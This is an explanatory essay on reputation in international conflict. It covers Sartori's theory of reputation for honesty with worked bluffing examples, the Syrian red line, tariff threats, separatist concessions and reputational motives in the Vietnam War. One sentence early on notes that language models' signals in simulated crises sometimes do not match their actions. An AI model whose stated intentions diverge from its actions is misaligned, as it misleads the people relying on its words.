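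Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein, unlike Khrushchev, used retreats and hesitations under Reagan, the elder George Bush and Bill Clinton to predict what Americans would do under George W. Bush. The two men may have been judging different traits. Khrushchev wanted to know whether Kennedy would take a risk, which depended heavily on Kennedy, while Saddam wanted to know how many deaths Americans would accept, which depended at least as much on a public that stayed the same when the president changed.

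## Is a caught bluff worse than an open concession?

Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein tried to estimate how much risk or loss Americans would accept. They could also have asked whether American leaders did what they said they would. Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) argues that diplomacy works because governments mostly avoid bluffing so that others will believe them later. A government can therefore make its threats more credible by openly giving way on lesser issues.

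Sartori studies *reputation for honesty*, which is others' beliefs about whether an actor will do what it says. A government that says it won't fight for an island, and then doesn't, has shown little resolve but has told the truth. Resolve and honesty can also differ in language models, whose signals in simulated crises sometimes don't match their actions.

### How a costless threat can carry information

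Sartori treats a diplomatic threat as *cheap talk*, a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker. On that view, every government should threaten whenever it wants something, and its opponents should ignore it. To explain how threats can still work, *The Might of the Pen* (2002) models diplomacy as an endlessly repeated game between similar states whose situations change over time. Each government knows how much it cares about the current issue, but its opponent doesn't. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants.

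In a hypothetical example, a war does a defender 30 units of damage, but the defender keeps whatever it fights for. Challengers back off 60 percent of the time when they believe its threats and 20 percent when they don't. The defender expects one later dispute over something it would certainly fight for. Being believed in that dispute would lower the chance of war from 80 to 40 percent, saving an expected 12 units of damage. A defender caught bluffing today loses that benefit.

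Suppose a challenger now demands something worth 5 units. Compared with conceding, a bluff has a 0.6 chance of saving 5 units and a 0.4 chance of losing 12, for an average loss of 1.8, so the defender does better to concede without a threat. If the issue is worth 15 units, a bluff gains 4.2 on average, so the defender bluffs. If the challenger attacks anyway, the defender retreats, because a war would leave it 15 units worse off than conceding at the start, while a caught bluff leaves it 12 units worse off. If the issue is worth 20 units, a war would leave it 10 units worse off, so it fights rather than retreats.

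| Value of the issue to the defender | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 8 | Concede without a threat |
| 8 to 18 | Threaten, but retreat if challenged |
| Above 18 | Threaten, and fight if challenged |

With two important disputes ahead instead of one, a defender caught bluffing loses 24 units, so it concedes anything worth less than 12 and makes only threats it would carry out. With no important disputes ahead, it threatens over everything, and a challenger learns nothing from a threat. The example holds the challengers' reactions fixed, although real challengers would back off less often if they knew that defenders bluffed a lot.

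Honesty can also lead to war. A defender that values an issue at 20 would never fight a 30-unit war over it if it had kept quiet, but will fight once it has made a threat. Sartori is still optimistic because she expects states to "trade" issues over time. Each gets its way more often on the issues it cares about most and concedes more often on the rest, and neither has to fight to learn which issues matter most to the other.

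Sartori's theory avoids two objections to reputations for resolve. The Soviet leaders Hopf studied didn't infer from a defeat in Angola that Americans would abandon Germany, but her theory doesn't require that inference. In her model, a government's willingness to fight can change completely between disputes, while its record of telling the truth still matters. Opponents also don't have to blame a bluff on bad character, which Mercer thinks they often fail to do. Once nobody believes a government's threats, it loses nothing by bluffing, and this is enough reason for opponents to keep doubting them.

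### Two kinds of advice

A government protecting a reputation for resolve has a reason to stand firm everywhere, as long as the losses from each stand aren't too large, but one protecting a reputation for honesty should threaten only where it would act. The second government should therefore concede the island worth 2 units quietly, however many other commitments it has.

| What the government did | Inference about resolve | Inference about honesty |
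|---|---|---|
| Threatened and acted | It is more willing to fight than observers thought | Its threats are reliable |
| Threatened and retreated | It is less willing to fight, and a public pledge makes the evidence stronger | Its threats are unreliable, even where it would fight |
| Conceded at once | It is less willing to fight, though a trivial issue proves little | Its word is as good as before |
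| Fought without warning | It is more willing to fight | It told no lie, but its silence no longer means consent |

The theories agree that a caught bluff is worse than an open concession but disagree about whether the concession does any harm, so only the third row can distinguish between them. The last row describes the United States in Korea in 1950. By Sartori's logic, the war made American silence a less reliable signal, so an adversary could no longer assume it was free to take another place that Washington had left out of its defense perimeter.

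The weak point in the advice is that challengers choose their demands. In Sartori's game, important and unimportant issues come up over time, and each side wins some of them. A real challenger who notices that an honest government concedes anything worth less than 8 units can ask for something worth 7 every year. The government can respond by announcing that it will treat the next small demand as part of the series and fight over the series. That threat is honest if the series is worth a war, but it returns the government to the kind of linkage that Schelling recommended.

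Governments can also avoid being caught bluffing by keeping their threats vague. Khrushchev's 1958 note on Berlin was ambiguous enough that he could drop the deadline and deny having bluffed. A vague threat is less risky for the government that makes it, but an opponent learns less from it.

### Does the record support the theory?

Sartori's historical case is China's failure to deter the United States in the autumn of 1950. On October 3, Premier Zhou Enlai told India's ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials dismissed the warning as a bluff, the troops crossed, and Chinese forces attacked them within weeks. Under Sartori's theory, China's earlier threats may help explain why the Americans didn't believe the warning. Earlier that year Beijing had vowed to take Taiwan, but it put off the invasion after Truman sent warships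 into the Taiwan Strait.

If Americans concluded from this that Chinese threats were empty, the unfulfilled threat hurt China's credibility just when China was telling the truth. But China had probably intended to invade Taiwan until the warships arrived, and outsiders can't easily tell a bluff from a sincere plan that became too dangerous. American officials also doubted China's warning because they distrusted the ambassador and thought China was too exhausted by its civil war to fight the United States.

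Sartori uses statistics to test whether a defender's record affects how disputes escalate, whether states begin them, and whether states attempt deterrence. She found that governments with reputations for honesty negotiated more effectively with foreign leaders. The escalation test suits her theory best, because governments issue their threats after a dispute has begun. Her result would then complement Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's, which concerns how often disputes start.

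Hidden weakness could explain her result as well as theirs, because a badly armed state may both get caught bluffing and lose disputes more often. Some bluffers also appear honest in the record, since a bluff that works looks the same as an honest threat.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data can't show whether an open concession does harm, because their measure of a bad record doesn't separate concessions from caught bluffs. If half of the countries that yielded had been caught bluffing, an average doubling in the risk of new challenges could mean that the risk tripled after a caught bluff and didn't rise after an open concession. It could also mean that the risk doubled after both.

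In Press's account of Berlin, however, Soviet threats became more credible even as Khrushchev's deadlines lapsed. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee success either. Most of the American threats that Pfundstein Chamberlain counted after the Cold War failed, even though the United States had a perfect record of carrying them out. She still accepts, in War on the Rocks, that America's general record probably influences how others judge its threats and promises. That fits a modest version of Sartori's theory, in which opponents take a reliable government's threats seriously but may resist anyway when they have more at stake.

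### Who pays for a broken threat?

The prospect of being caught bluffing deters a leader only if he expects to suffer for it. *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) compares what happens when a reputation for honesty belongs to the country with what happens when it belongs to the leader.

Citizens have a reason to remove a leader who was caught bluffing if foreigners blame him and not the country, since otherwise foreigners will doubt his successor too. In the example above, a country whose leader nobody believes loses 12 units in the next important dispute, and a successor with a clean record avoids that loss. A leader who expects to be removed for a caught bluff will bluff less, since he stands to lose his office as well as his credibility, and foreigners who understand this will be readier to believe him.

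Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy should work better when leaders are accountable at home. In their model, citizens remove a leader because they need one whom foreigners will believe. This differs from *audience costs*, the punishment voters may inflict on a leader simply for backing down. A dictator whom nobody can remove loses only his share of the damage to the country, so his threats should be less credible.

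The argument depends on foreigners not holding a leader's bluff against the successor. In the survey by Renshon and colleagues, about half of the effect of a record of standing firm remained after even a powerful leader left office. If a reputation for honesty works the same way, citizens would recover only about half of the 12 units by changing leaders, and a popular leader might stay in office after being caught bluffing.

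### The red line in Syria

President Obama's warning to Syria in August 2012 was firm but vague. He said that movement or use of chemical weapons would change his calculations and bring "enormous consequences", but not how much movement or which consequences. Harvey and Mitton put clarity first among their four requirements for a credible threat, followed by commitment, capability and resolve. By their count, the Syrian military carried out 11 chemical attacks without an American response before the sarin attack of August 2013. Obama's warning may have been too vague for any one of these smaller attacks to expose it as a bluff.

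After the sarin attack, Obama asked Congress to authorize air strikes. Critics such as Stephen Walt said he had been foolish to draw the line and shouldn't fight to restore his credibility. Obama kept warships in the eastern Mediterranean, and a Senate committee approved a resolution allowing up to 60 days of operations, with a possible 30-day extension. Then Secretary of State John Kerry remarked, apparently without planning to, that Assad could avoid the strikes by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the offer and persuaded Assad to accept. Syria admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons and joined the treaty banning them.

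Harvey and Mitton regard this as a victory for coercive diplomacy. Assad and President Vladimir Putin gave up something valuable because they thought an American air campaign was too likely and too dangerous, even though Kerry had promised it would be "unbelievably small." If a broken threat destroyed a government's credibility, Assad should have ignored this threat after a year of unpunished attacks.

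But Assad may have doubted the threat and still taken the deal, just as Kennedy's advisers could have doubted Soviet threats and still held back over Cuba. To use invented numbers, if Assad's arsenal was worth 10 units to him and strikes would have done 40 units of damage, any chance of strikes above one in four made the deal worth taking. Obama also relied on ships and a request to Congress, whereas Sartori's theory is about words. A government whose statements have lost credibility may still be able to convince an opponent by visibly preparing to fight, which takes more time and money than a statement.

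Those who think the episode damaged American credibility point out that the strikes never came. France had been ready to join them, and its leaders learned that an American threat could depend on a vote in Congress. The agreement also proved incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and investigators for the United Nations and the international chemical weapons watchdog blamed the Syrian government. The attack shows that Assad had kept or rebuilt some of his stockpile and was willing to use it, but not that the events of 2013 influenced his decision, since a different president was in office and responded with cruise missiles.

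How much observers thought Obama had damaged his credibility probably depended on what they took his threat to mean. He broke his word if he had promised air strikes, but if he had promised "enormous consequences," Syria's loss of most of its chemical arsenal might qualify. Governments that had wanted the strikes for other reasons, such as weakening Assad in the civil war, had the most reason to read the threat as a promise of air strikes.

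Keeping the promise to strike Syria wouldn't necessarily have protected America's reputation either, because war-weariness can damage it too. Schwartz, who wrote *Dovish Reputation Theory*, argues in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* that this is more likely when the aim is regime change, few direct security interests are involved, losses are high, or the war ends in defeat. A few days of air strikes would have met only the condition about security interests, but a longer campaign that drew the United States into the civil war could have met all four.

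### Threats withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's tariff threats have come much closer together than most military threats. In April 2025 he imposed steep tariffs on dozens of countries and suspended most of the increases within hours after they took effect. In May he threatened the European Union with a 50 percent tariff, then postponed it two days later. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries over his plan to acquire Greenland, and dropped the threat within days. Investors had already nicknamed the pattern "TACO," for "Trump always chickens out."

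Under Sartori's theory, each withdrawal should have made the next threat less effective, and the nickname suggests that investors did discount the threats. Yet the European Union accepted a 15 percent tariff in July 2025, after Trump had threatened 30. A government that asks for 30 and settles for 15 may have been making an opening bid, which isn't a bluff if everyone understands it that way. The other side then learns that the president wants something, but not what he would do if he didn't get it.

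Disbelief can also make a threat easier to carry out. Falling markets helped push Trump into suspending the April tariffs. Investors who expect another retreat have no reason to sell when he makes a new threat, so the pressure behind his earlier retreats may be missing.

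## Does fighting one separatist movement deter the next?

President Trump made tariff threats to dozens of governments with different amounts of power and different things to lose, so the others may have learned very little when he backed down to one of them. A government that faces separatists offers a cleaner test because it rules several ethnic groups, any of which may one day demand autonomy or independence, and each can watch how it treats the others. Such disputes are also common. In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (2006) wrote that almost half of all armed conflicts since 1980 had been between a government and an ethnic minority over self-determination.

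Walter, who also ran the chain-store game with Tingley, thinks these governments behave like the chain store. They fight early separatists to discourage later ones, even when the early fight itself leaves them worse off. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, set out four conditions that her theory requires. The government must expect further demands. The groups and their demands must be similar enough that how the government treats one matters to another. The groups must be able to see what the government did, and they must be unsure how resolute it is, since otherwise they would learn nothing from its conduct.

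Critics doubt that a reputation carries over much from one international dispute to another, mainly because the disputes differ so much. Two minorities that seek self-rule from the same ministers and face the same army are about as similar as real challengers get. If a reputation carries over little between them, it is hard to see why it would carry over much between Quemoy and Berlin.

### Walter's evidence

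Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, studied separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Her main analysis covers 86 movements in 51 countries. She used a four-step scale to score the most each movement ever got: nothing, reforms that didn't involve territory, territorial autonomy, or independence. To measure how many challengers a government might face later, she counted the country's ethnic groups, assuming that any of them might someday make a claim. She also estimated the value of the land that might be disputed.

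Walter found that governments conceded less where there were more groups and more valuable land at stake. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) reproduced her main result in *SDM*. Based on their figures, Walter's estimate is that ten more ethnic groups in a country, with nothing else different, would raise a movement's chance of getting nothing from 50 percent to about 84 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

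Governments that had refused one movement were also significantly less likely to face a second or third. Refusal may not be the cause, however, since a strong army could explain both the refusal and the lower risk of later challenges, as it could in disputes between states.

In her other article, Walter used data on all ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000. Groups were more likely to seek self-determination if the government had given in to earlier separatists, as her theory predicts, and also if it was unlikely to face more challengers afterward. The second result concerns the government's incentives rather than its record, as in the last round of the chain-store game.

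Her 2009 book, *Reputation and Civil War*, adds laboratory experiments and two country histories. Its chapter titles describe Indonesia as having "many ethnic groups, few demands" and the Philippines as having "few ethnic groups, many demands." Her theory predicts this contrast, because Manila had fewer future challengers to deter and so less reason to refuse demands. According to the publisher's description, Jakarta fought in East Timor and Aceh to discourage Indonesia's other minorities from trying to secede, not to maintain sovereignty.

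Indonesia did see few new movements. Sambanis and colleagues count four in its early years and six in 2012, while India went from nine to 22. But Myanmar went from seven to 13, although its government has fought Karen separatists since the 1940s. East Timor was also an odd place to set an example, since it was a former Portuguese colony that Indonesia invaded in 1975, and no other part of the country had that history. When Indonesia let the East Timorese vote on independence in 1999, activists in Aceh demanded a referendum of their own. But guerrillas had been fighting in Aceh since the 1970s, and the fall of the dictator Suharto in 1998 had encouraged both movements, so the demand is not clear evidence that the vote spread separatism.

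### Do governments with more minorities concede less?

Sambanis and colleagues doubted Walter's data. They compiled a list of 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries from 1945 to 2012, more than twice as many as earlier lists had. The list Walter used had missed many peaceful movements, especially in rich countries. About 55 percent of the movements on that list had turned violent, compared with 30 percent on the new list for the same years.

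Sambanis and colleagues also disagreed with Walter about what governments had done. Of the 51 movements that both had coded, Walter recorded no concession in 59 percent of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues did so in only 4 percent. Walter recorded none for the Nagas and Tripuris in India, for example, though India gave each of them a state of their own. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, because Sambanis and colleagues counted modest reforms and offers that never took effect, such as the power-sharing deal that Chechnya rejected in 1997. An observer might not see weakness in such an offer. But even when they counted only substantial concessions that the government had largely carried out, they found no concession in only 16 percent of cases.

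The table shows what each dataset implies for a movement that would otherwise have an even chance of getting nothing, if its country had ten more ethnic groups.

| Data on concessions | Chance of getting nothing |
|---|---|
| Walter's own | 84% |
| Walter's sample, with 35 of the 86 movements recoded | 66% |
| The same, under the strict definition | 54% |
| New random sample of 101 movements | 42% |
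| The same, under the strict definition | 21% |

In the new sample, governments with more ethnic groups conceded more, if anything. The strict version of that result is unlikely to be due to chance. India is the most diverse country in Walter's sample and accounts for almost a tenth of the movements. Without it, her estimate falls by half and could be due to chance.

A count of ethnic groups is a crude measure of future challengers, since most groups will never try to secede. The count is also the same for every movement in a country, so it can't explain why India treated separatists more harshly in Kashmir, which Pakistan also claims, than in Assam in the 1980s and 1990s. Sambanis and colleagues accept that governments may still worry about setting precedents under conditions that Walter's theory doesn't specify. But the claim that governments usually fight separatists for their reputation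 now has little statistical support.

### Do other groups rebel after a concession?

Governments could overestimate or underestimate how much reputation matters, so researchers also need to know how other separatist groups behave. Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, examined territorial concessions to separatists around the world from 1989 to 2004. She considered two ways a concession might lead to new conflicts. It might show that a government gives in, which matters mostly to other groups under the same government, or it might inspire people, including those in neighboring countries. She found no sign that concessions led to new separatist conflicts, either within countries or across borders.

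Success abroad may still affect groups in less visible ways. *The risk of domino secessions*, a study of the Western Balkans, argues that secession conflicts there are connected through the perceptions of political elites, so the outcome of one can change expectations and strategies in another. This could happen without anyone learning about a particular government's resolve.

Bormann and Savun tried to explain why Walter and Forsberg disagreed. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013, leaving out countries with only two groups because no third group could observe a concession there. They recorded when a group gained regional autonomy or a share of power in the central government, and whether it had fought first. They then checked whether other groups began an armed conflict over territory that killed at least 25 people in a year. They assumed that the influence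 of a concession halves every three years.

The table gives the estimated change in a watching group's odds of starting a rebellion soon after a concession, compared with a group that has seen none.

| What another group received | Which groups are watching | Change in the odds of rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy after fighting | All | 3.6 times as high |
| Autonomy without fighting | All | 0.7 times, could be due to chance |
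| Autonomy after fighting | Those without autonomy or a share of central power | About 15 times as high |
| Power-sharing after fighting | All | 7 times as high |
| Power-sharing without fighting | All | 0.8 times, could be due to chance |
| Power-sharing after fighting | Those without a share of central power | About 15 times as high |

The estimates for concessions without fighting are very uncertain. For autonomy, the data fit anything from a large fall in the odds to a rise of three and a half times. Bormann and Savun therefore have good evidence that concessions after a war are dangerous, but weaker evidence that peaceful ones are safe. They also found that groups in countries with more ethnic groups were less likely to rebel, as Walter would expect if those governments have more reason to fight.

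The definition of a concession explains less of the disagreement than it may seem to. Walter's book combined concessions to peaceful and violent movements, while Forsberg counted only those that followed armed rebellion. Bormann and Savun find the latter dangerous, so Forsberg's narrower definition should have made her more likely to find a domino effect.

The difference seems to come from which groups were watching and when. Walter used a data set of minorities already at risk of discrimination, who are the most likely to rebel. Forsberg looked for an average effect across all groups, which would hide a strong effect on a few. She also studied only the years after the Cold War. Bormann and Savun found that autonomy set off other rebellions mostly before 1990, while power-sharing did so only afterward. Forsberg may therefore be right about autonomy in the period she studied, but her result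 does not cover power-sharing.

### What the other groups learn

If groups learned only about resolve, a government that gave way without a fight would face the most rebellions, because it had shown the least willingness to resist. Bormann and Savun found no such effect. They argue that groups copy whichever method has won concessions for others, whether peaceful protest or rebellion.

India fits this account. In the 1950s Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence. Other language groups then demanded their own states, but without organized armed conflict. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread in the northeast. In 1989 a leader of the Bodo rebels said that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force," and cited its accords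 with three other armed movements. Historians of crises between states rarely find a challenger who cites a government's treatment of others so plainly, although rebel leaders also have reason to present violence as the only way to win concessions.

Bormann and Savun also found fewer new rebellions after wars the rebels had won, and more after wars the government had won but followed with a grant of autonomy. Other groups may have attributed a rebel victory to the rebels' strength, which they couldn't count on matching. A concession from a government that had just won showed that even failed rebels could gain something.

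Reputation therefore seems to carry over substantially when the government and the issue stay the same, but how much still depends on how similar the cases are. Sambanis and colleagues suggest that beating a weak movement is unlikely to deter a strong one. They also doubt that independence for Puerto Rico would set a precedent for Hawaii or Texas, which are full American states.

The result for groups that already have autonomy or a share of power is harder to interpret. They may have learned as much about the government as other groups did but had too little to gain from rebelling, like the most cautious challenger in the earlier model.

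Most groups with a grievance do nothing about it. Bormann and Savun estimate that a concession after fighting adds a little over 2.5 percentage points to an excluded group's risk of rebelling in the first year, from a baseline of about 0.2 percent implied by their figures. With the effect halving every three years, the added risk comes to roughly 6 points over a decade. Governments in their data exclude four groups on average, so one such concession would cause about a quarter of an additional conflict. By the earlier inequality, fighting on for reputation alone is worthwhile only if the conflict this prevents would do more than four times the net damage of the present one.

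Even that makes fighting look too attractive, because a war also encourages other groups to rebel. In Bormann and Savun's data, a group's odds of rebelling were about twice as high if its government had fought another armed conflict in the past year. Bormann and Hammond explain in *A Slippery Slope* (2016) that one war can increase other groups' motives and opportunities to rebel, since repression adds to their grievances and a weak state can't stop every rebellion.

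Other errors would make the estimate understate how much concessions encourage later rebellions. Governments probably refuse to concede when they expect other movements to follow, so the concessions in the data may come from the countries where that was least likely. The estimate also leaves out peaceful demands, which can become violent later. According to Ratner's *Struggle for Self-Determination*, newer research by Germann and Sambanis starts from the observation that almost all civil wars begin as nonviolent disputes. In the list of 464 movements, those that became violent took more than six years on average to do so. Under Bormann and Savun's assumption, an earlier concession would have lost three-quarters of its influence by then, so their method might miss a rebellion that began with a peaceful demand inspired by that concession.

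## Does concern for reputation cause needless or longer wars?

A government that refuses one minority's demands to discourage other minorities knows which groups it is trying to influence. American officials had a broader audience in mind when they went to war in Vietnam partly to protect their country's reputation, since they hoped to impress nearly all its allies and adversaries.

On March 24, 1965, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted a plan for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that weighted American aims in Vietnam. *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), reprinted by Hostos Community College, gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would hurt America's "reputation as a guarantor," 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbors out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. By these weights,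 if a defeat had not changed how other governments saw the United States, only 30 percent of the case for the war would have remained.

### How reputation shaped the choice in 1965

McNaughton saw three ways to prevent a collapse in South Vietnam: bombing the North until it gave up, sending large numbers of troops, or negotiating an exit. He doubted that the first two would work, and he objected to the third because it would probably lead to humiliation.

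That July, McNamara rejected withdrawal on the same grounds. McNamara (1965) wrote that the terms would almost certainly humiliate the United States and badly damage its "future effectiveness on the world scene." He recommended increasing the American and allied force from 16 combat battalions to 44, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. The Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-up of U.S. Forces* (2011) explains that 44 battalions made more sense than 17 once officials had agreed neither to leave nor to settle for a stalemate. Concern for reputation therefore influenced the decision mainly by ruling out the alternatives. It did not make officials confident of winning, and according to the excerpt in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, McNaughton thought that even 200,000 to 400,000 American troops would have only an even chance of a "win" by 1968.

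George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the only senior official who argued for cutting American losses. He also cared about reputation, and in his memorandum *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam* (Teaching American History) he looked for a way to leave without the appearance of a "precipitate and undignified withdrawal." He and McNaughton disagreed about whether leaving early was worse than fighting and losing.

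In January, McNaughton (1965) wrote in *A Pentagon Official Observes the Situation in South Vietnam* that the damage to America's reputation depended on how South Vietnam was lost as well as whether it was lost. In March he wrote that, however badly things went in Southeast Asia, the United States should come out of the war looking like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and been bloodied. The earlier two-type model partly supports him, because a defender who stands firm and then backs down looks more resolute than one who backs down at once. But McNaughton also wanted other governments to think the United States was competent, and a long, unsuccessful war could hurt that reputation.

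Ball thought a later defeat would be more humiliating. He warned Johnson that once the United States had suffered heavy casualties, it could not stop short of complete success without humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than success.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could prolong a war. Suppose withdrawing now would do a government 40 units of reputational harm. Each year of fighting does 10 units of damage and, if it doesn't bring victory, adds 10 units to the harm from withdrawing afterward. If the government considers one year at a time, it should fight for another year only if its chance of winning that year is above 40 percent. After five years without victory, withdrawing would do 90 units of harm, and another year is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 20 percent. The government would therefore keep fighting at odds that would have led it to withdraw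 at the start.

American officials knew that their involvement in Vietnam had raised the stakes. A 1964 policy paper, in Vancouver Island University's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, noted that American involvement since 1954 would make a communist victory more damaging because other countries now saw the war as a test case. Johnson later said that if the United States dishonored its commitment to South Vietnam, it would dishonor forty or more other alliances (Dafoe 2012, *Resolve, Reputation, and War*). The last American combat troops left in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later.

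The earlier evidence from Soviet leaders and European allies suggests that the defeat did little damage to the alliances Johnson had in mind. But these observers were judging a country that had fought for eight years, and they might have judged a withdrawal in 1965 more harshly, so the evidence doesn't prove Ball right. McNaughton had also listed ways to limit the damage from a bad outcome. One was to publicize South Vietnam's peculiar difficulties, such as its long borders and weak government, so that others would blame the defeat on circumstances. Another was to leave after the next coup or anti-American outburst in Saigon. If these measures could have worked in 1965, the reputational case for escalation was weaker than his weights implied.

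The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out in War on the Rocks that Mikhail Gorbachev considered damage to the Soviet reputation one of the most important objections to withdrawing. He took power in 1985, and the last Soviet troops left in 1989.

### Using force to repair a reputation

A government that has just retreated may look for a chance to show that it will still fight. Saigon fell on April 30, 1975, and Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* on May 12. President Gerald Ford sent Marines to an island where he thought the Cambodians were holding the crew. The crew wasn't there, and the Cambodians released them at about the time the Marines landed. Forty-one American servicemen died, about as many people as were in the ship's crew. Twenty-three of them died in a helicopter crash in Thailand before the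 assault.

Ford wanted to repair America's reputation, the motive Jervis stressed, but he also wanted to prevent another long captivity. North Korea had captured the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and held its crew for 11 months. The fall of Saigon probably made his government quicker to use force, but it might have attempted a rescue anyway.

In *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts* (2010), Clare and Danilovic looked for the same behavior in rivalries between 1816 and 1999. They argue that a state has the most reason to rebuild its reputation when it has failed in past disputes and faces several rivals, since each rival may have noticed the failures. They found that such states start and escalate conflicts more often.

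Requiring several rivals helps rule out revenge, or a wish to recover losses, as an explanation, because a state with only one enemy can have those motives too. But a state with several rivals probably also lives in a dangerous region, where disputes are common for other reasons.

### Do leaders who care more about reputation fight more?

Politicians often use reputational arguments to win support for policies they favor, as Brutger and Kertzer note in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*. A leader who publicly cites credibility may therefore want the war for other reasons. McNaughton's memorandum was secret, which makes it better evidence of motive, though officials also choose arguments they think will persuade their superiors.

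Counting how often leaders mention reputation can't solve this problem. Dafoe notes that Richard Ned Lebow judged standing or revenge to be the main motive in 73 of the 94 wars he analyzed. But standing is a state's rank among others, not its reputation for resolve, and a historian has to decide which of several motives was the main one. A better test compares leaders in similar positions who differ in how much they care about reputation.

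Dafoe and Caughey's *Honor and War* (2016) makes this comparison among American presidents. Psychologists have found that white Southerners are more likely than other Americans to endorse violence when honor is at stake. In experiments, insulted Southerners became more upset and acted more aggressively than insulted Northerners. If presidents raised in the South carry this "culture of honor" into office, they should see backing down as more harmful than other presidents do, and so be readier to use force once a dispute has begun, hold out longer and concede less often.

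An earlier version of the study, in Dafoe's dissertation, classifies 11 presidents as Southern and compares 64 two-country disputes under them with 128 under other presidents. Southern presidents entered disputes at about the same rate as the others, roughly 1.6 a year. But under Southern presidents, the United States was almost twice as likely to use force, its disputes lasted almost twice as long, and it was almost three times as likely to win.

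These differences could be a coincidence, since 11 presidents is a small group. To test this, Dafoe and Caughey shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents at random many times. Differences as strong as the real ones, taking all three outcomes together, appeared in about 3 percent of the shuffles. They then ran 96 versions of the test, matching presidents who took office in similar conditions and changing who counted as Southern. The typical figure rose to about 7 percent, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

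The comparison is more convincing because foreign policy rarely decides elections, and because three of the Southern presidents, including Johnson, took office when a non-Southern president died. Fredrik Logevall argues that John F. Kennedy would not have escalated in Vietnam if he had lived, partly because, unlike Johnson, he didn't treat the war as a test of his manliness. But McNamara, a Californian whom Kennedy had appointed, also recommended escalation to avoid humiliation.

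Concern for honor can also make people reluctant to get involved. Richard Russell of Georgia, who led the Southern senators, was wary of going into Vietnam because he thought there was no turning back once the flag was committed. This may help explain why Southern presidents didn't enter more disputes than others. The United States also won more often under Southern presidents, so the study doesn't show that their fights were needless. A leader known to hate backing down may get concessions that another leader wouldn't.

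In a second test, Dafoe compared leaders' early conduct with their later conduct. New leaders should care more about reputation, partly because they have more years to benefit from it, and he found the differences he expected. This agrees with Wu and Wolford's finding on new leaders. Because the test compares each leader with himself, a lasting trait such as aggressiveness can't explain the result, although growing experience might.

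### Personalities and organizations

In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders high in *self-monitoring*, a personality trait, are more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve. People high in this trait pay close attention to the impression they make and change their behavior to improve it. She also argues that hawks aren't always more willing than doves to fight for reputation. Her main cases are Jimmy Carter, who was low in self-monitoring, and Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, who were high.

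Bill Clinton was not especially hawkish, but he argued for force on reputational grounds after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu, Somalia, in October 1993. He sent more troops, saying that if the United States left at once, aggressors and terrorists would conclude that killing Americans was the best way to change American policy. He also announced that the troops would leave within six months. Saddam Hussein still counted Somalia as an American retreat, so the brief reinforcement seems to have made little impression on him.

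An adviser's job may influence how much weight he gives to reputation. Don Casler argues in *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) that diplomats consider what others will think of their country, while military officials consider what its forces can do. He presented hypothetical crises to more than 250 American national security officials and analyzed older surveys of elites. He concluded that the organization officials work for shapes when they want to fight for credibility. A president who mostly hears from diplomats may therefore hear more about reputation than one who mostly hears from generals.

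The Vietnam debate fits Casler's theory only in part. Secretary of State Rusk made the strongest case that the commitment had to be kept everywhere, and the Joint Chiefs talked mostly about bombing routes, ports and airfields. But Ball, who worked for Rusk, and McNaughton, who worked in the Pentagon and gave reputation most of the weight, were exceptions. The theory is about tendencies, so a few exceptions don't refute it.

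### When is it a mistake?

By the earlier inequality, even a war fought purely for reputation can be rational if it prevents challenges that would do more damage than the war. Such a war is wasteful if observers learn nothing from it or were never close to making a challenge. An ordinary country can expect few extra challenges after a retreat, so fighting for reputation would prevent few. Even a stand that works as a signal can still fail if it uses up the forces needed against the next challenger, as Treisman warned.

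Joshua Schwartz's *Dovish Reputation Theory* suggests that fighting may make a government look less resolute. A war can leave the public and its leaders weary and less willing to fight again, and foreign governments that notice this weariness lower their estimate of the country's resolve.

Schwartz's tests, which included the survey experiments on the public and members of the British Parliament, support both steps. The harm from war-weariness could equal or exceed the benefit of not having backed down. He also analyzed party manifestos and records of disputes, and studied the First World War and the 1991 war against Iraq. The manifestos help test the first step because they show what politicians thought voters wanted after a war.

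Members of Parliament are a better sample than the public because they help decide whether their country goes to war. They also illustrated the first step in August 2013, when the House of Commons voted against joining strikes on Syria and many members mentioned the Iraq War. But the leaders of a hostile state deciding whether to attack may judge war-weariness differently than British legislators do. They may, for example, think that a weary public would still support a war over something important.

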